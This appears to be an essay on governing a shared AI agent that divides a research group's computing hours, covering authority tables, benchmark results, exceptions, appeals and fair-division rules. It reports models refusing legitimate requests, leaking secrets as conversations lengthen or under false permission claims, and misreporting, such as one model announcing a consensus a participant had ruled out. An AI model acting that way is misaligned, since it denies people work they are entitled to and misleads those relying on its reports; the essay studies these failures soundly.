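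Both companies also give guidance on people and things that are not principals. Claude should treat instructions from them, such as a command in an email or a search result, as information, but still behave decently towards the people among them. One of the five values in the revised Model Spec is care, which includes attending to "the circumstances of those affected". *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new version. A user tells ChatGPT about her pregnancy in one conversation and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should not mention the pregnancy.

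The operator has to decide how many hours Eve should get, since care and discretion of this kind don't determine that. The operator also has to decide whether she counts as a principal while she is away. Mowshowitz quotes another passage, under which the model may help users reflect on what they want but shouldn't treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Even if the agent expects that Ben would gladly give up ten hours, it still has to ask him.

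Sometimes the person talking to an agent isn't its principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations where the agent represented one person and spoke to another. In one example, an agent is selling a used car and knows that the owner would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, an agent that simply helps whoever is speaking reveals that figure.

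Nine of the models failed in at most 19.5% of test runs, but three failed in at least 53.6%. Those three failed mostly by refusing legitimate requests, including those of the person they represented, and seldom leaked anything. Farid's agent could make either mistake, by telling the sales representative the group's budget or by refusing to tell Farid. The table should therefore list what each person may know as well as what each may decide.

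### Whether models obey stated priorities

A model may be given the table and still not follow it. Yang and colleagues, who proposed the weighted sum of users' utilities, also built Muses-Bench, which tests whether models obey stated priorities. The latest version of their paper covers 26 models on three tasks.

In the instruction-following task, two to ten users send a model instructions, some of which conflict. Each user has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a top executive, and the instruction from the user with the higher level takes priority. In 304 scenarios, the model lists the instructions it would accept. In another 1,298, it has to carry them out, and software checks whether it met simple requirements such as a 100-word limit.

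Yang and colleagues score the list of accepted instructions with a measure called $F_1$. If $A$ is the set of instructions the model accepts, and $V$ is the set it should accept, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times |A \cap V|}{|A| + |V|}$$

where $|A \cap V|$ is the number of instructions in both sets. Suppose Dev, who has the highest authority in this case, tells the agent to stop all jobs on Friday evening. Ana tells it to keep hers running all weekend, Ben asks for a start on Tuesday, and Chloe wants a usage report. The agent should accept every instruction except Ana's, so $|V| = 3$.

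| What the agent accepts | $F_1$ |
|---|---|
| Dev, Ben and Chloe | $2 \times 3 / (3 + 3) = 1$ |
| Dev and Ben | $2 \times 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80$ |
| Everyone, including Ana | $2 \times 3 / (4 + 3) \approx 0.86$ |

The measure penalises both wrong refusals and wrong acceptances, but here an agent that refuses nobody scores higher than one that wrongly refuses Chloe. An operator who worries mainly about agents giving in should count wrong acceptances separately.

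In the access-control task, the model guards something confidential, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. People not on the list also try to get it, and in some versions they pressure the model, play a role or falsely claim permission. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who learn nothing they shouldn't, and the utility score is the share of authorised users who get what they asked for. In the meeting task, the model has to find a time that suits everyone who must attend. In half of the 216 meeting scenarios, people reveal some constraints only when asked.

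The table gives results for six of the models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Choosing instructions ($F_1$) | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 83.0 |
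| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 72.1 |

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, had the highest average of all 26 models, at 90.5. But it was worse than four other models in the table at choosing whose instructions to follow, the skill that matters most to the research group. An average over tasks is a poor guide for an operator whose agent mainly does one of them. The figures will also go out of date, and gpt-6.1-sol is already newer than any OpenAI model tested here.

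Models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2 to 91.2, GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2 to 86.8, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 86 to 62. Competing messages can't explain all of this, because when Yang and colleagues removed everyone except the person with the highest authority, Qwen3-30B improved by 11 points but Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 7 points worse.

They also tried something very like an authority table, giving four models a register of verified identities, roles and authority levels, together with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. These results are disappointing compared with the large effect of Wei and colleagues' one-paragraph policy. The register probably added little because the models in Muses-Bench already had everyone's authority level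 and instructions to follow the higher one. In the experiment on promises, the policy supplied a rule that the agent had lacked. A written table probably helps most where the agent would otherwise have to guess.

Privacy and usefulness often conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost everything from people who shouldn't see it, but failed to serve about 40% of authorised requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all of them but leaked far more. Li and Shi found a similar trade-off and think it is structural. GLM-5.3's scores of 98.1 and 92.9 are some evidence against that, at least where the model has an explicit list of who may see what.

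An agent can behave very differently when other people are present. GPT-5.2 fulfilled 99.5% of authorised requests when the authorised user was alone with it, but only 60.3% when others were in the conversation. It was also less secure in private, with a privacy score of 68.1 when an attacker was alone with it, compared with 100 when others were present. An agent tested only in private chats may therefore behave quite differently in a shared channel.

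Protection also weakened as conversations went on. Over ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 to 77.8, and by the end it had leaked something in 36% of the conversations. GPT-5.2 didn't weaken at all, but its low utility score shows that it was less useful as a result. The steepest decline usually came in the first six rounds. Pressure and false claims of permission made surprisingly little difference compared with plain requests, so the length of the conversation may be the greater danger. One older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, revealed a secret session code while still insisting that it couldn't give access to the vault the code belonged to.

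Scheduling meetings was the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 failed in a fifth of cases. In one conversation, a participant called Rupert said he could manage only 11:00 or 14:00 on Wednesday. Llama-3-70B announced a consensus on 10:30, told Rupert that this time worked for him too, and closed the discussion. When a single organiser spoke for everyone, with the same people and constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 points in the four models tested. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of who has said what. A structured form for requests might help a shared agent do this.

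In *Harness-MU*, Fan, Nie and Dai (2026) moved permission checks from the model to ordinary software, which sets each user's permissions before the model writes and blocks forbidden information afterwards. In tests of four models on Muses-Bench, this prevented leaks under every kind of attack and raised utility by 28 to 39 points.

### Obedience and fairness

All these scores measure how well a model obeys priorities that the researchers chose. Suppose Farid wrote a rule that Ana may take anyone's hours whenever she likes. An agent that gave her Eve's 15 hours every week would deserve full marks on such a test. A high score on Muses-Bench is a good sign that a model will follow the table, but it is no evidence that the table is fair. The instruction-following task also uses a single ranking of people for all matters, so it doesn't test whether a model can obey Dev about maintenance and ignore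 him about hours.

Yang and colleagues warn that "encoding seniority alone risks reinforcing organizational power asymmetries". In most workplaces, senior people don't always get their way. A senior researcher may feel embarrassed to take a beginner's slot for the third week running, or a manager may notice and step in. An agent instructed to favour the senior person would do so every time, in conversations that nobody else may read. The people who lose out would also be the least able to get the rule changed. These are strong reasons to assign authority by matter, and to let the people affected read the table and comment on it before the agent starts using it.

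Farid's policy might begin with this clause.

> Each member decides what to request and may change or withdraw only their own request. Farid decides the rules for dividing the hours, and the agent divides the hours within those rules. Chloe may make urgent changes to the rules while Farid is away, until 31 January. Dev decides when the machines stop for maintenance. The agent identifies people by their signed-in accounts, never by what a message claims about its sender. A change to the rules takes effect only when it appears on the policy page. If someone gives an instruction about a matter that someone else decides, the agent does not act on it. It tells the speaker whose decision it is, asks that person, and leaves things as they are until it has an answer. If this clause does not cover a matter, the agent asks Farid. Nobody gains authority from their job title, writing skill or number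 of messages, but the agent still considers any new fact, whoever supplies it.

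## Choosing rules, judgment, exceptions and appeals

Farid's clause establishes who decides each matter, but not how much freedom they have. He could give the agent a formula for dividing the hours, tell it to divide them sensibly, or keep the hardest choices for himself. If the agent has too little freedom, it will refuse requests that everyone in the group would think reasonable, but if it has too much, Ana has a reason to send a seventh message.

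### Limiting discretion

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American professor of administrative law, studied the discretion of government officials in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He thought governments should abolish the discretion that officials don't need and confine, structure and check the rest. Confining discretion means setting its outer limits, mainly through rules. Structuring it means influencing how officials choose within those limits, mainly by making them work in the open. Checking it means having someone else supervise and review their decisions.

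Farid could confine the agent's discretion with a rule that nobody may receive more than 60 hours a week, structure it by requiring the agent to post a reason for each decision where every member can read it, and check it by looking over some of the decisions each month.

Davis wanted "the optimum degree for each power in each set of circumstances" rather than as much control as possible. In *Culp: Discretionary Justice* (1970), a review of the book, the sociologist Albert Reiss objected that Davis never explained how to find that degree. Davis also offered no before-and-after evidence that his remedies reduced injustice. Reiss guessed that openness protects people best but is also the easiest safeguard to subvert, since a judge can settle in chambers what the public expects to hear in court. Ana could similarly press the agent in private messages while the group sees only the result. The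 posted reason should therefore include a link to the request.

Reiss pointed out that rules also create discretion, because someone has to decide which rule applies. Davis admired the US federal tax regulations, which filled more than 4,000 double-column pages, although he expected people to rebel against excessive detail. A language model can process that much text, but a longer rulebook also gives it more ways to justify whatever answer it was already likely to give, and Ben still has to understand the rules that apply to him.

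### When a rule costs less than judgment

The work involved in creating and applying a policy is one guide to how much of it to fix in advance. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules, whose content is decided in advance, with standards, whose content is decided only when a case arises. "Requests close at noon on Monday" is a rule, and "ask in good time" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards usually take more work to use, both for people trying to work out what they may do and for whoever later judges what they did.

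A simple version of this comparison shows why frequency matters. Let $F$ be the extra cost of writing a rule, $r$ the cost of applying it to one case, and $s$ the cost of settling one case under a standard. Over $n$ cases, the rule is cheaper when

$$F + nr < ns, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{F}{s - r}$$

Suppose a group takes four hours to agree on a rule about late requests. Each late request then takes one minute to settle, compared with 13 minutes if the member has to guess what counts as "good time" and explain the delay. The rule saves 12 minutes per case, so it makes up for the four hours after 20 cases. That takes less than five months if someone is late every week, but the rule isn't worth making if someone is late only once a year.

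An agent changes this calculation because it can judge a case in seconds. Most of the remaining burden of a standard falls on the users, who have to predict what the agent will accept. Kaplow argued that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. Ben can split his work into jobs under eight hours if he knows that those can always run overnight, but he can't plan if he knows only that the agent will be reasonable.

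Kaplow also distinguished when someone settles a rule's content from how detailed the rule should be. A rule can contain a dozen conditions, while an agent told to weigh everything on the spot might judge crudely, in practice favouring the longest message. A simple rule also produces errors. The Monday deadline shuts out Eve, who had no connection, but lets in anyone who reserves hours early just in case. A more detailed rule would reduce both errors but take longer to write and read.

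### Decisions that invite lobbying

Discretion can also lead people to spend valuable time trying to influence decisions. The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this in firms, where employees have reason to do so because they usually get no compensation when a later decision goes against them, and changing jobs is costly. In *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design* (1988), he concluded that an efficient organisation limits its managers' discretion, especially over decisions that greatly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation.

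Suppose Ana and Ben both want the same slot on Thursday night. It is worth 10 to Ana and 9 to Ben, and each would lose 2, in time and annoyance, by arguing for it. If the group tosses a coin, Ben gets the slot half the time, which loses 1, so the average loss is 0.5. If the agent decides after hearing both arguments, the group loses 4, even if the agent always picks Ana.

They would both be better off if they agreed not to argue, but each has a reason to break the agreement. Suppose someone who argues alone always gets the slot, and the two have equal chances if both argue or neither does. The table shows what each can expect, after subtracting the effort of arguing.

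| | Ben argues | Ben stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Ana argues | Ana 3, Ben 2.5 | Ana 8, Ben 0 |
| Ana stays quiet | Ana 0, Ben 7 | Ana 5, Ben 4.5 |

Ana and Ben each gain by arguing, whatever the other does. In this version the agent chooses no better than a coin toss would, yet both argue and end up with 5.5 in total instead of the 9.5 they could expect from a coin toss.

More generally, if the slot is worth $v_1$ to one person and $v_2$ to another who values it less, and each spends $c$ on arguing, perfect judgment beats a coin toss only when

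$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} > 2c$$

With $c = 2$, the two values must differ by more than 8. This condition is a little too strict when one person's need is much greater, because someone who would gain only 1 from the slot won't spend 2 arguing for it. Judgment is therefore worthwhile only when needs differ a lot.

The agent may find it hard to keep a promise to ignore lobbying, for reasons Milgrom and Roberts (1990) explained. To encourage effort, a manager might promise to promote the most productive worker. But when the job opens, the manager will want to promote whoever is best qualified for it. Workers foresee this and spend their time polishing their credentials. The manager also can't stop listening altogether, because the people who want something often have the information needed to decide.

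Farid has the same difficulty. If he tells the agent to disregard every message after Monday noon, Ana may write on Tuesday that she no longer needs 20 of her hours, and ignoring her would waste them. He can keep his word more easily than a manager can, because he can use software to hold late messages back until the agent has divided the hours. But the group would then lose any useful information in those messages. Milgrom and Roberts count such losses as part of the harm lobbying does, along with the time people spend on it and the bad decisions it causes. Promotion by seniority, for example, gives people less to lobby for, but it puts some less able people in important jobs.

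They also describe how De Beers, which supplied more than 80% of the world's diamonds in 1980, avoided haggling. Buyers said in advance what they wanted, and De Beers offered each one a single box at a fixed price. A buyer could inspect the stones and report one in the wrong category, but couldn't bargain over the price or the selection. Buyers who refused a box got no more invitations. The research group could copy the fixed offer without excluding members who refuse it. The agent would announce each member's hours. Members could report a factual error or give hours back, but they couldn't negotiate for more.

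AI-written messages weaken part of this argument. If Ana and Ben each lose only 0.1 by having their assistants argue for them, open judgment wastes 0.2 in total, less than the coin toss loses. But open judgment keeps that advantage only if the agent picks the right person more than 70% of the time, and the agent would be choosing between two polished cases for almost equal needs.

### Whether an agent gives the same answer twice

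Judgment is even less attractive if the agent's answer depends on when someone asks. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested this with records of homeless households in St. Louis. They gave a model the questionnaire answers of two households at a time and asked which should get the more intensive help. The model compared a random 40% of all possible pairs, and a standard method turned its choices into a complete ranking. They then repeated the process with the same model and households.

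They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For $n$ people, if $d_i$ is the difference between person $i$'s two positions,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose an agent ranks the research group Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Eve on one run and Chloe, Dev, Ana, Ben, Eve on the next. Chloe and Dev have replaced Ana and Ben in the first two places. Four people have moved two places each, so the squared differences add up to 16 and the rank correlation is 0.2. Most correlations in the study were about this low or slightly higher.

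| Households | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The answers that best predicted a household's place in the ranking also changed between runs. Neither model's rankings correlated strongly with the official vulnerability scores (between −0.20 and 0.22), although those scores also have critics.

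These results are alarming, but the models were small and are now old. The researchers had to run them on their own computers to keep the records confidential. In a separate test on ten published pairs of households, they could use larger models, including GPT-4. The larger models usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair ten times, but they didn't apply one principle consistently across pairs.

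The same group returned to the question a year later, again with small models. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguished agreement between runs from consistency within a run. A model is inconsistent within a run if it puts Ana ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Chloe and Chloe ahead of Ana. They counted these circles, $T$, and compared them with the largest number possible, $T_{\max}$:

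$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}$$

Five people form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circles, so an agent with two circles scores 0.6. A Llama model was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets, including those on emergency patients and homeless households. A Qwen model agreed best between runs on all four but was usually the least consistent within a run. An operator who measured only one kind of consistency could therefore choose the wrong model. Neither measure detects a steady bias, since an agent that always put Ana first could score perfectly on both.

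Agreement between runs also depends on how many comparisons go into a ranking. Part of the instability reported in *Street-Level AI* may come from the random choice of pairs, but this probably isn't the main cause, because even in the smallest group each household was compared with about 130 others.

Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.2, on the work of nurses who advise patients by telephone. The model read a short note about a caller and chose one of five urgency levels. The researchers ran 50 cases ten times each with four methods. One method required the model to follow a nursing guideline step by step. The model answered the guideline's yes-or-no questions, and ordinary software then looked up the recommendation attached to the most urgent question answered "yes".

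| Method | Cases where the answer varied | Average accuracy | Cases wrong on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 66% | 12 |
| Model with web search | 26% | 71% | 9 |
| Model with the guideline to read | 12% | 92% | 1 |
| Model following the guideline step by step | 6% | 97% | 0 |

GPT-5.2 was fairly consistent even on its own, but it often repeated the same wrong answer, usually because it rated a case as more urgent than it was. Most of the improvement came from giving it the right guideline, and following the steps added a little more. This is good evidence for written rules, but the guideline's own publisher wrote the cases, each to test a particular question in it, so a system that followed the guideline was bound to do well. On two sets of cases from elsewhere, the system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts thought those cases lacked the detail that the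 guideline needed, and the system had no way to get it.

Anthropic's shop supports the same conclusion. Anthropic considered making Claudius follow procedures one of the most effective changes of the second phase. Claudius had tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery dates for new products. Once it had to check both with its research tools before quoting, its prices were higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters" because procedures preserve what an organisation has learned from its mistakes. Several other things changed at the same time, so the shop is weaker evidence than the nursing test.

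An agent that decides inconsistently rewards persistence even if pressure doesn't sway it. Suppose it grants a borderline request 20% of the time, deciding independently in each new conversation. Ben asks once and has a 20% chance. Ana asks in six separate conversations, so her chance of at least one "yes" is $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74%.

The agent could run each close case several times and take the majority answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when AI models judged other models' work, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. That many runs is practical for an important decision, but voting removes only random variation. A simpler remedy for repeated asking is to record the first answer and keep it until somebody supplies a new fact.

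### Sorting the decisions

The research group should set rules for decisions that come up often, that members need to predict, or that mainly move a benefit from one person to another. The agent should use its judgment when a decision depends on details no rule could list, as long as a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. A person should decide when a mistake could do serious harm, when the kind of case is new, or when the relevant facts are private.

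| Decision | How to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When requests close | Rule | It comes up every week, and members plan around it |
| Which of two eligible jobs gets a popular slot | Rule, with a coin toss | The group gains little from choosing, and both members would argue |
| How to fit a job around a maintenance stop | Agent's judgment | It depends on technical details, and nobody else loses hours |
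| Whether a vague request needs a follow-up question | Agent's judgment | Asking is cheap |
| Whether to take back hours already promised to someone | Farid | The member may have built a week's work around them |
| Whether to allow a new kind of exception | Farid | It will affect later cases |

The coin toss should use an ordinary random number generated by software and recorded in the log, because a language model asked to pick at random may pick some options more often than others. The way some decisions are made also needs to change over time. If the agent has judged twenty similar requests in the same way, Farid can turn the pattern into a rule so that members don't have to guess. If a rule keeps producing exceptions, it probably needs rewriting.

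### Making an exception

A lenient agent can do the most damage to a good rule when it makes exceptions. Davis warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", because an official who spares one person can decline to spare the next. The remedy is to base each exception on a fact about the case instead of on who the person is. Before departing from a rule, the agent should take these steps:

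1. Name the fact that justifies the exception.
2. Check it against something other than the request.
3. Ask whether everyone with that fact would get the same, and whether the group could afford it.
4. Look for others with that fact and offer them the same, whether or not they have asked.
5. Record the fact and the outcome as a precedent, where every member can read it.

Ana wants all 60 of her hours, even if the ordinary division gives her fewer. In her first message she explains the size and purpose of her job, as every member does, and her next five messages add only urgency. The procedure therefore stops at the first step. The agent can tell her kindly that it has found no ground for an exception, and say what kind of fact would justify one.

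Suppose Ana replies that she lost 12 hours when her last three runs crashed. The agent can check this in the cluster's logs, which show that a faulty machine caused two of the crashes, which lost her 9 hours, and a bug in her own program caused the third. She has a good case for getting back the 9 hours lost to faulty equipment, but not the other 3, unless the group wants to compensate everyone for bugs.

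The agent then searches the logs for other members who lost time on the same machine. It finds that Ben lost 4 hours and never mentioned it. Because this is a new kind of exception, the agent takes it to Farid with both names and the total of 13 hours. Farid approves it. The agent gives Ana 9 hours back and offers Ben 4, and the group divides the remaining 87 in the usual way. Under the precedent, members recover hours lost to faulty equipment if the logs confirm the loss.

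It is fair that Ana gained by writing, because she supplied a fact the agent had missed. Her message also helped Ben. The next member who loses hours this way won't have to ask, because the agent can find the fault in the logs and apply the precedent itself.

The third step does the most to prevent favouritism. Suppose Ana asks for extra hours because she has a conference deadline. If Chloe and Dev have deadlines in the same month, the group can't give all three extra hours out of the same 100. A deadline is then too common to justify an exception, though the group might decide to consider deadlines in the ordinary division.

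### Cases that don't fit

Critics have long objected that rules fail people whose circumstances nobody foresaw. Evidence from St. Louis supports this objection, since caseworkers there who departed from simple rules tended to give better housing to the households that would benefit most. Uniform rules can also harm an unusual group. Milgrom and Roberts describe how the conglomerate Tenneco bought Houston Oil and Minerals in 1980 and planned to run it independently. Houston had paid key staff large bonuses, but a Tenneco executive insisted on "the same standard of compensation" for everyone. Within a year, Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts think interference from the centre was the most likely cause, though one company's history can't prove it.

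Language models may make the problem worse. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) reports that models without special training overwhelmingly refused to depart from a stated policy, even where people would have done so. Training them on people's explanations of their own decisions helped considerably, and 50 examples were enough for OpenAI's models. The models tested are now more than a year old. Still, an agent that refused reasonable exceptions when asked politely but gave in too easily under pressure would be especially bad for Ben, because only people like Ana would ever receive an exception.

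The five steps are meant to answer this objection by letting the agent consider any relevant fact, however unusual. They work well for Eve, who asks on Tuesday because she had no connection on Monday, which the agent can confirm from her fieldwork plan. The agent would treat anyone else in her position the same way, and the group can easily accommodate that.

They work less well if Chloe is ill and doesn't want her colleagues to know. The agent can't check her illness in a log, and a public precedent could reveal it. Asking for a medical certificate might put her off. The agent should send her to Farid, who can decide in private and record only that a member received 10 hours for a confidential reason. That makes the exception harder for others to verify, so someone outside the group could review Farid's private exceptions once a year to limit the risk of favouritism.

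The steps are weakest when no single fact justifies the exception. Dev's job might be nearly finished, his visiting supervisor might be leaving on Friday, and a short extension might save a month's delay, but none of these would be enough alone. An experienced colleague would see at once that Dev should have the hours, but might struggle to say which fact decided it. The agent can treat the combination as one fact and ask whether it would make the same exception for anyone else in that position. The answer is nearly always yes, because nobody else is in that position, so the test no longer protects against favouritism. Cases like this should go to a person too.

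The reply therefore only partly answers the objection. A named fact catches many unusual cases, and Farid can catch some of the others, but the group will still miss some exceptions that a wise and impartial judge would have made. That loss seems acceptable for computing time. It would be much harder to accept in a homelessness service, where a wrong refusal can put a family on the street and a caseworker who has met them may know things that aren't in any record. Such a service should leave more decisions to people, even though that costs more.

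Another risk is that members will learn from precedents which facts win exceptions. After Ana's exception, someone might blame faulty equipment for every crash. A precedent should depend on a record that the member can't alter, such as the cluster's own logs. If a precedent turns out to be a mistake, Farid should also be able to cancel it for future cases, and he should notify everyone who might have relied on it.

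### Appeals and random review

Some refusals will be wrong, so members need a way to challenge them. An appeal should contain a fact that the agent didn't have, or show that it got a recorded fact or a rule wrong. If Ana appeals by repeating that her work is urgent, the agent should reply with a link to its earlier reasons. This doesn't disadvantage her if she has a real case, and it removes the benefit of asking again until the answer changes. The agent should help Ben put his appeal into words if he asks, so that the requirement doesn't favour people who argue well.

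The appeal should then go to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision. A second copy of the same model is not independent enough, because it is likely to share the first one's blind spots, as the shop's AI manager did. Taking eleven votes from one model has the same limitation. Davis believed that a jury of twelve is better than one juror because its members check one another's weaknesses, though Reiss knew of no research that confirmed this. Even if Davis was right, his argument depends on the jurors having different weaknesses.

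In the research group, Farid can review the agent's decisions, and the head of a neighbouring group can review his. The reviewer should see the original request, the new fact, the rule, any precedents and what other members would lose. The reviewer doesn't need Ana's five urgent messages. The agent shouldn't write the only summary of the case, because it could repeat the mistake that led to the appeal.

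Like complaints, appeals reveal wrong refusals but not wrong grants. Suppose an agent grants 200 requests a month, 20 of them wrongly, and refuses 50, 5 of them wrongly. If four of the five wrongly refused users appeal, the operator will learn about most of the wrong refusals but none of the wrong grants. The agent will look too strict, although it wrongly grants four times as many requests as it wrongly refuses.

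The operator can correct this by also checking a random sample of grants. A sample of 20 would contain two wrong ones on average, with about an 89% chance of containing at least one. One month's sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, but combining several months would improve it. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks grants that look suspicious will mostly find the kinds of mistake they already expect. The operator should also check some refusals that nobody appealed, since people like Ben may have accepted a wrong answer.

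A grant found to be wrong usually shouldn't be revoked. If Chloe has already run her job, she can't return the hours, and she may have done nothing wrong. The review is meant to correct the rule or the agent's instructions, taking into account both wrong grants and wrong refusals. The research group makes so few decisions that Farid could check five grants and five refusals a month in under an hour. He might add this clause to the policy.

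The agent follows the published rules on deadlines, hours and ties. It uses its own judgment only where the choice takes nothing from another member. Its answer stands until someone supplies a new fact or shows that it got a fact or a rule wrong. Before making an exception, the agent names the fact that justifies it, checks that fact, and considers whether the group could make the same exception for every member in that position. If so, it offers the exception to all of them, including those who have not asked, and records the reason on the precedents page. Farid decides new kinds of exception, cases that involve private facts, and cases that no single fact can settle. A member may appeal within seven days by stating the new fact or the mistake. Farid reviews the agent's decisions, and the head of a neighbouring group reviews Farid's. Each month Farid also checks five grants and five refusals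 that the software picks at random. If a grant was wrong, Farid corrects the rule or the instructions, but the member keeps any hours already used.

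## Dividing a limited resource among users

Under Farid's policy, the agent must follow a published rule for dividing hours, but the group still has to choose that rule. The group's members need 135 hours this week and have 100. Suppose the agent knows from Eve's fieldwork plan that she needs 15 hours.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
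| Most insistent first | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| In proportion to requests | 44.4 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| In proportion, after Ana doubles her request | 61.5 | 15.4 | 10.3 | 5.1 | 7.7 |
| Max-min fairness | 27.5 | 27.5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Max-min fairness, after Ana doubles her request | 27.5 | 27.5 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Proportional shares look much fairer than serving the most insistent person first, since everyone gets about 74% of what they asked for. An hour that Ana needs counts as much as an hour that Dev needs, which makes sense if large jobs are large for good reasons. But proportional shares reward exaggeration. If Ana asks for 120 hours, she gets 61.5, which is more than she can use, and everyone else loses about 31% of their share. If the others doubled their requests too, the shares would return to where they started, and the agent would no longer know what anybody needed.

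### Max-min fairness

Max-min fairness, which engineers use to share the capacity of computer networks, starts from equal shares and passes on whatever people don't need.

1. Divide the 100 hours equally, which gives each of the five members 20.
2. Take back what people can't use. Dev needs only 10 hours and Eve only 15, so 15 hours are left over. Chloe needs exactly 20.
3. Divide the 15 hours between Ana and Ben, who still need more. Each gets another 7.5, for a total of 27.5.

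With more members, the agent might have to repeat the last two steps several times. At the end, nobody can get more unless someone with the same amount or less gives something up. If $c_i$ is the number of hours person $i$ asks for, that person's share is

$$x_i = \min(c_i, \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the level at which the shares add up to 100, here 27.5. Any request above 27.5 has the same result, so Ana gains nothing by asking for 120, and the agent doesn't have to investigate whether she really needs 60.

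This protection against exaggeration is rare. Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, considered people who each have an ideal amount and like a share less the further it is above or below that amount. He proved that the uniform rule is the only rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting, no other division would help one person without hurting another, and the result depends on what people ask for, not on who they are. When there is too little to go round, the uniform rule is the same as max-min fairness. Weymark (1999), in *Sprumont's characterization of the uniform rule when all single-peaked preferences are admissible*, extended the result to preferences that can jump, for example at the hour when a job finishes.

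The result depends on several assumptions, including that everybody has an equal claim. Dev, Eve and Chloe get everything they need, while Ana gets 46%, although needing a lot of computing isn't greedy in itself. A group that thinks the hours belong equally to its members will accept this more easily than one that thinks they belong to its projects.

The rule also assumes that each account represents a different user. If Ana had a second account and asked for 30 hours from each, she would get 37.5 hours in total, while Ben and Chloe would get only 18.75 each. The same would happen if a visiting student filed requests on her behalf.

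Gifts create another loophole. Suppose Dev asks for 30 hours, although he needs only 10. Dev, Ana and Ben each get 21.7. If Dev gives Ana the 11.7 he can't use, she ends up with 33.3 hours, nearly 6 more than before, and Ben gets that much less. Farid's authority table currently allows such gifts. He could close the loophole by changing the table so that unused hours return to the group.

Finally, the rule doesn't account for urgency. If Ana's deadline is this week and Ben's is next month, Ben might agree to lend her 20 hours and take them back later. A recorded swap would allow this without giving Ana more hours over the month.

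### Weights and the Nash product

A group can allow for unequal claims by giving people weights. Person $i$ then gets $\min(c_i, w_i\lambda)$, so someone with a weight of 2 gets twice as much as someone with a weight of 1, unless either needs less than their weighted share. If Ana has a weight of 2 because her thesis is due, she gets 37.5 hours, and Ben and Chloe get 18.75 each.

A second account would have given her the same thing, so weights need as much protection from abuse as identities do. Weights let the group account for real differences in need, which plain max-min fairness can't do, but they also give members a reason to lobby for higher ones. Farid can limit this by tying each weight to a fact that anyone can check, such as a thesis date, and ending it when the fact no longer applies.

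Another approach is to choose the division with the largest Nash product, which is what you get by multiplying everyone's utilities together:

$$U_1 \times U_2 \times \dots \times U_N$$

When utility is the number of useful hours, the weighted sum that Yang and colleagues proposed gives the same score to every division that wastes nothing. The product varies among them because an hour is a larger percentage gain for someone with 10 hours than for someone with 40, so moving an hour to the person with less raises the product. In the research group, maximizing the product gives the same division as max-min fairness.

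The two rules lead to different divisions when people produce results at different rates. Suppose Ben and Chloe share 30 hours, and Ben produces three results an hour while Chloe produces one.

| Aim | Ben's hours | Chloe's hours | Ben's results | Chloe's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 30 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Max-min fairness, applied to results | 7.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Largest product | 15 | 15 | 45 | 15 |

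Maximizing the product is a reasonable compromise between a rule that leaves Chloe with nothing and one that gives Ben less because he is productive. It also removes one reason to exaggerate, because if Chloe says each of her results is ten times as important as she first claimed, every possible product becomes ten times larger and the best division stays the same.

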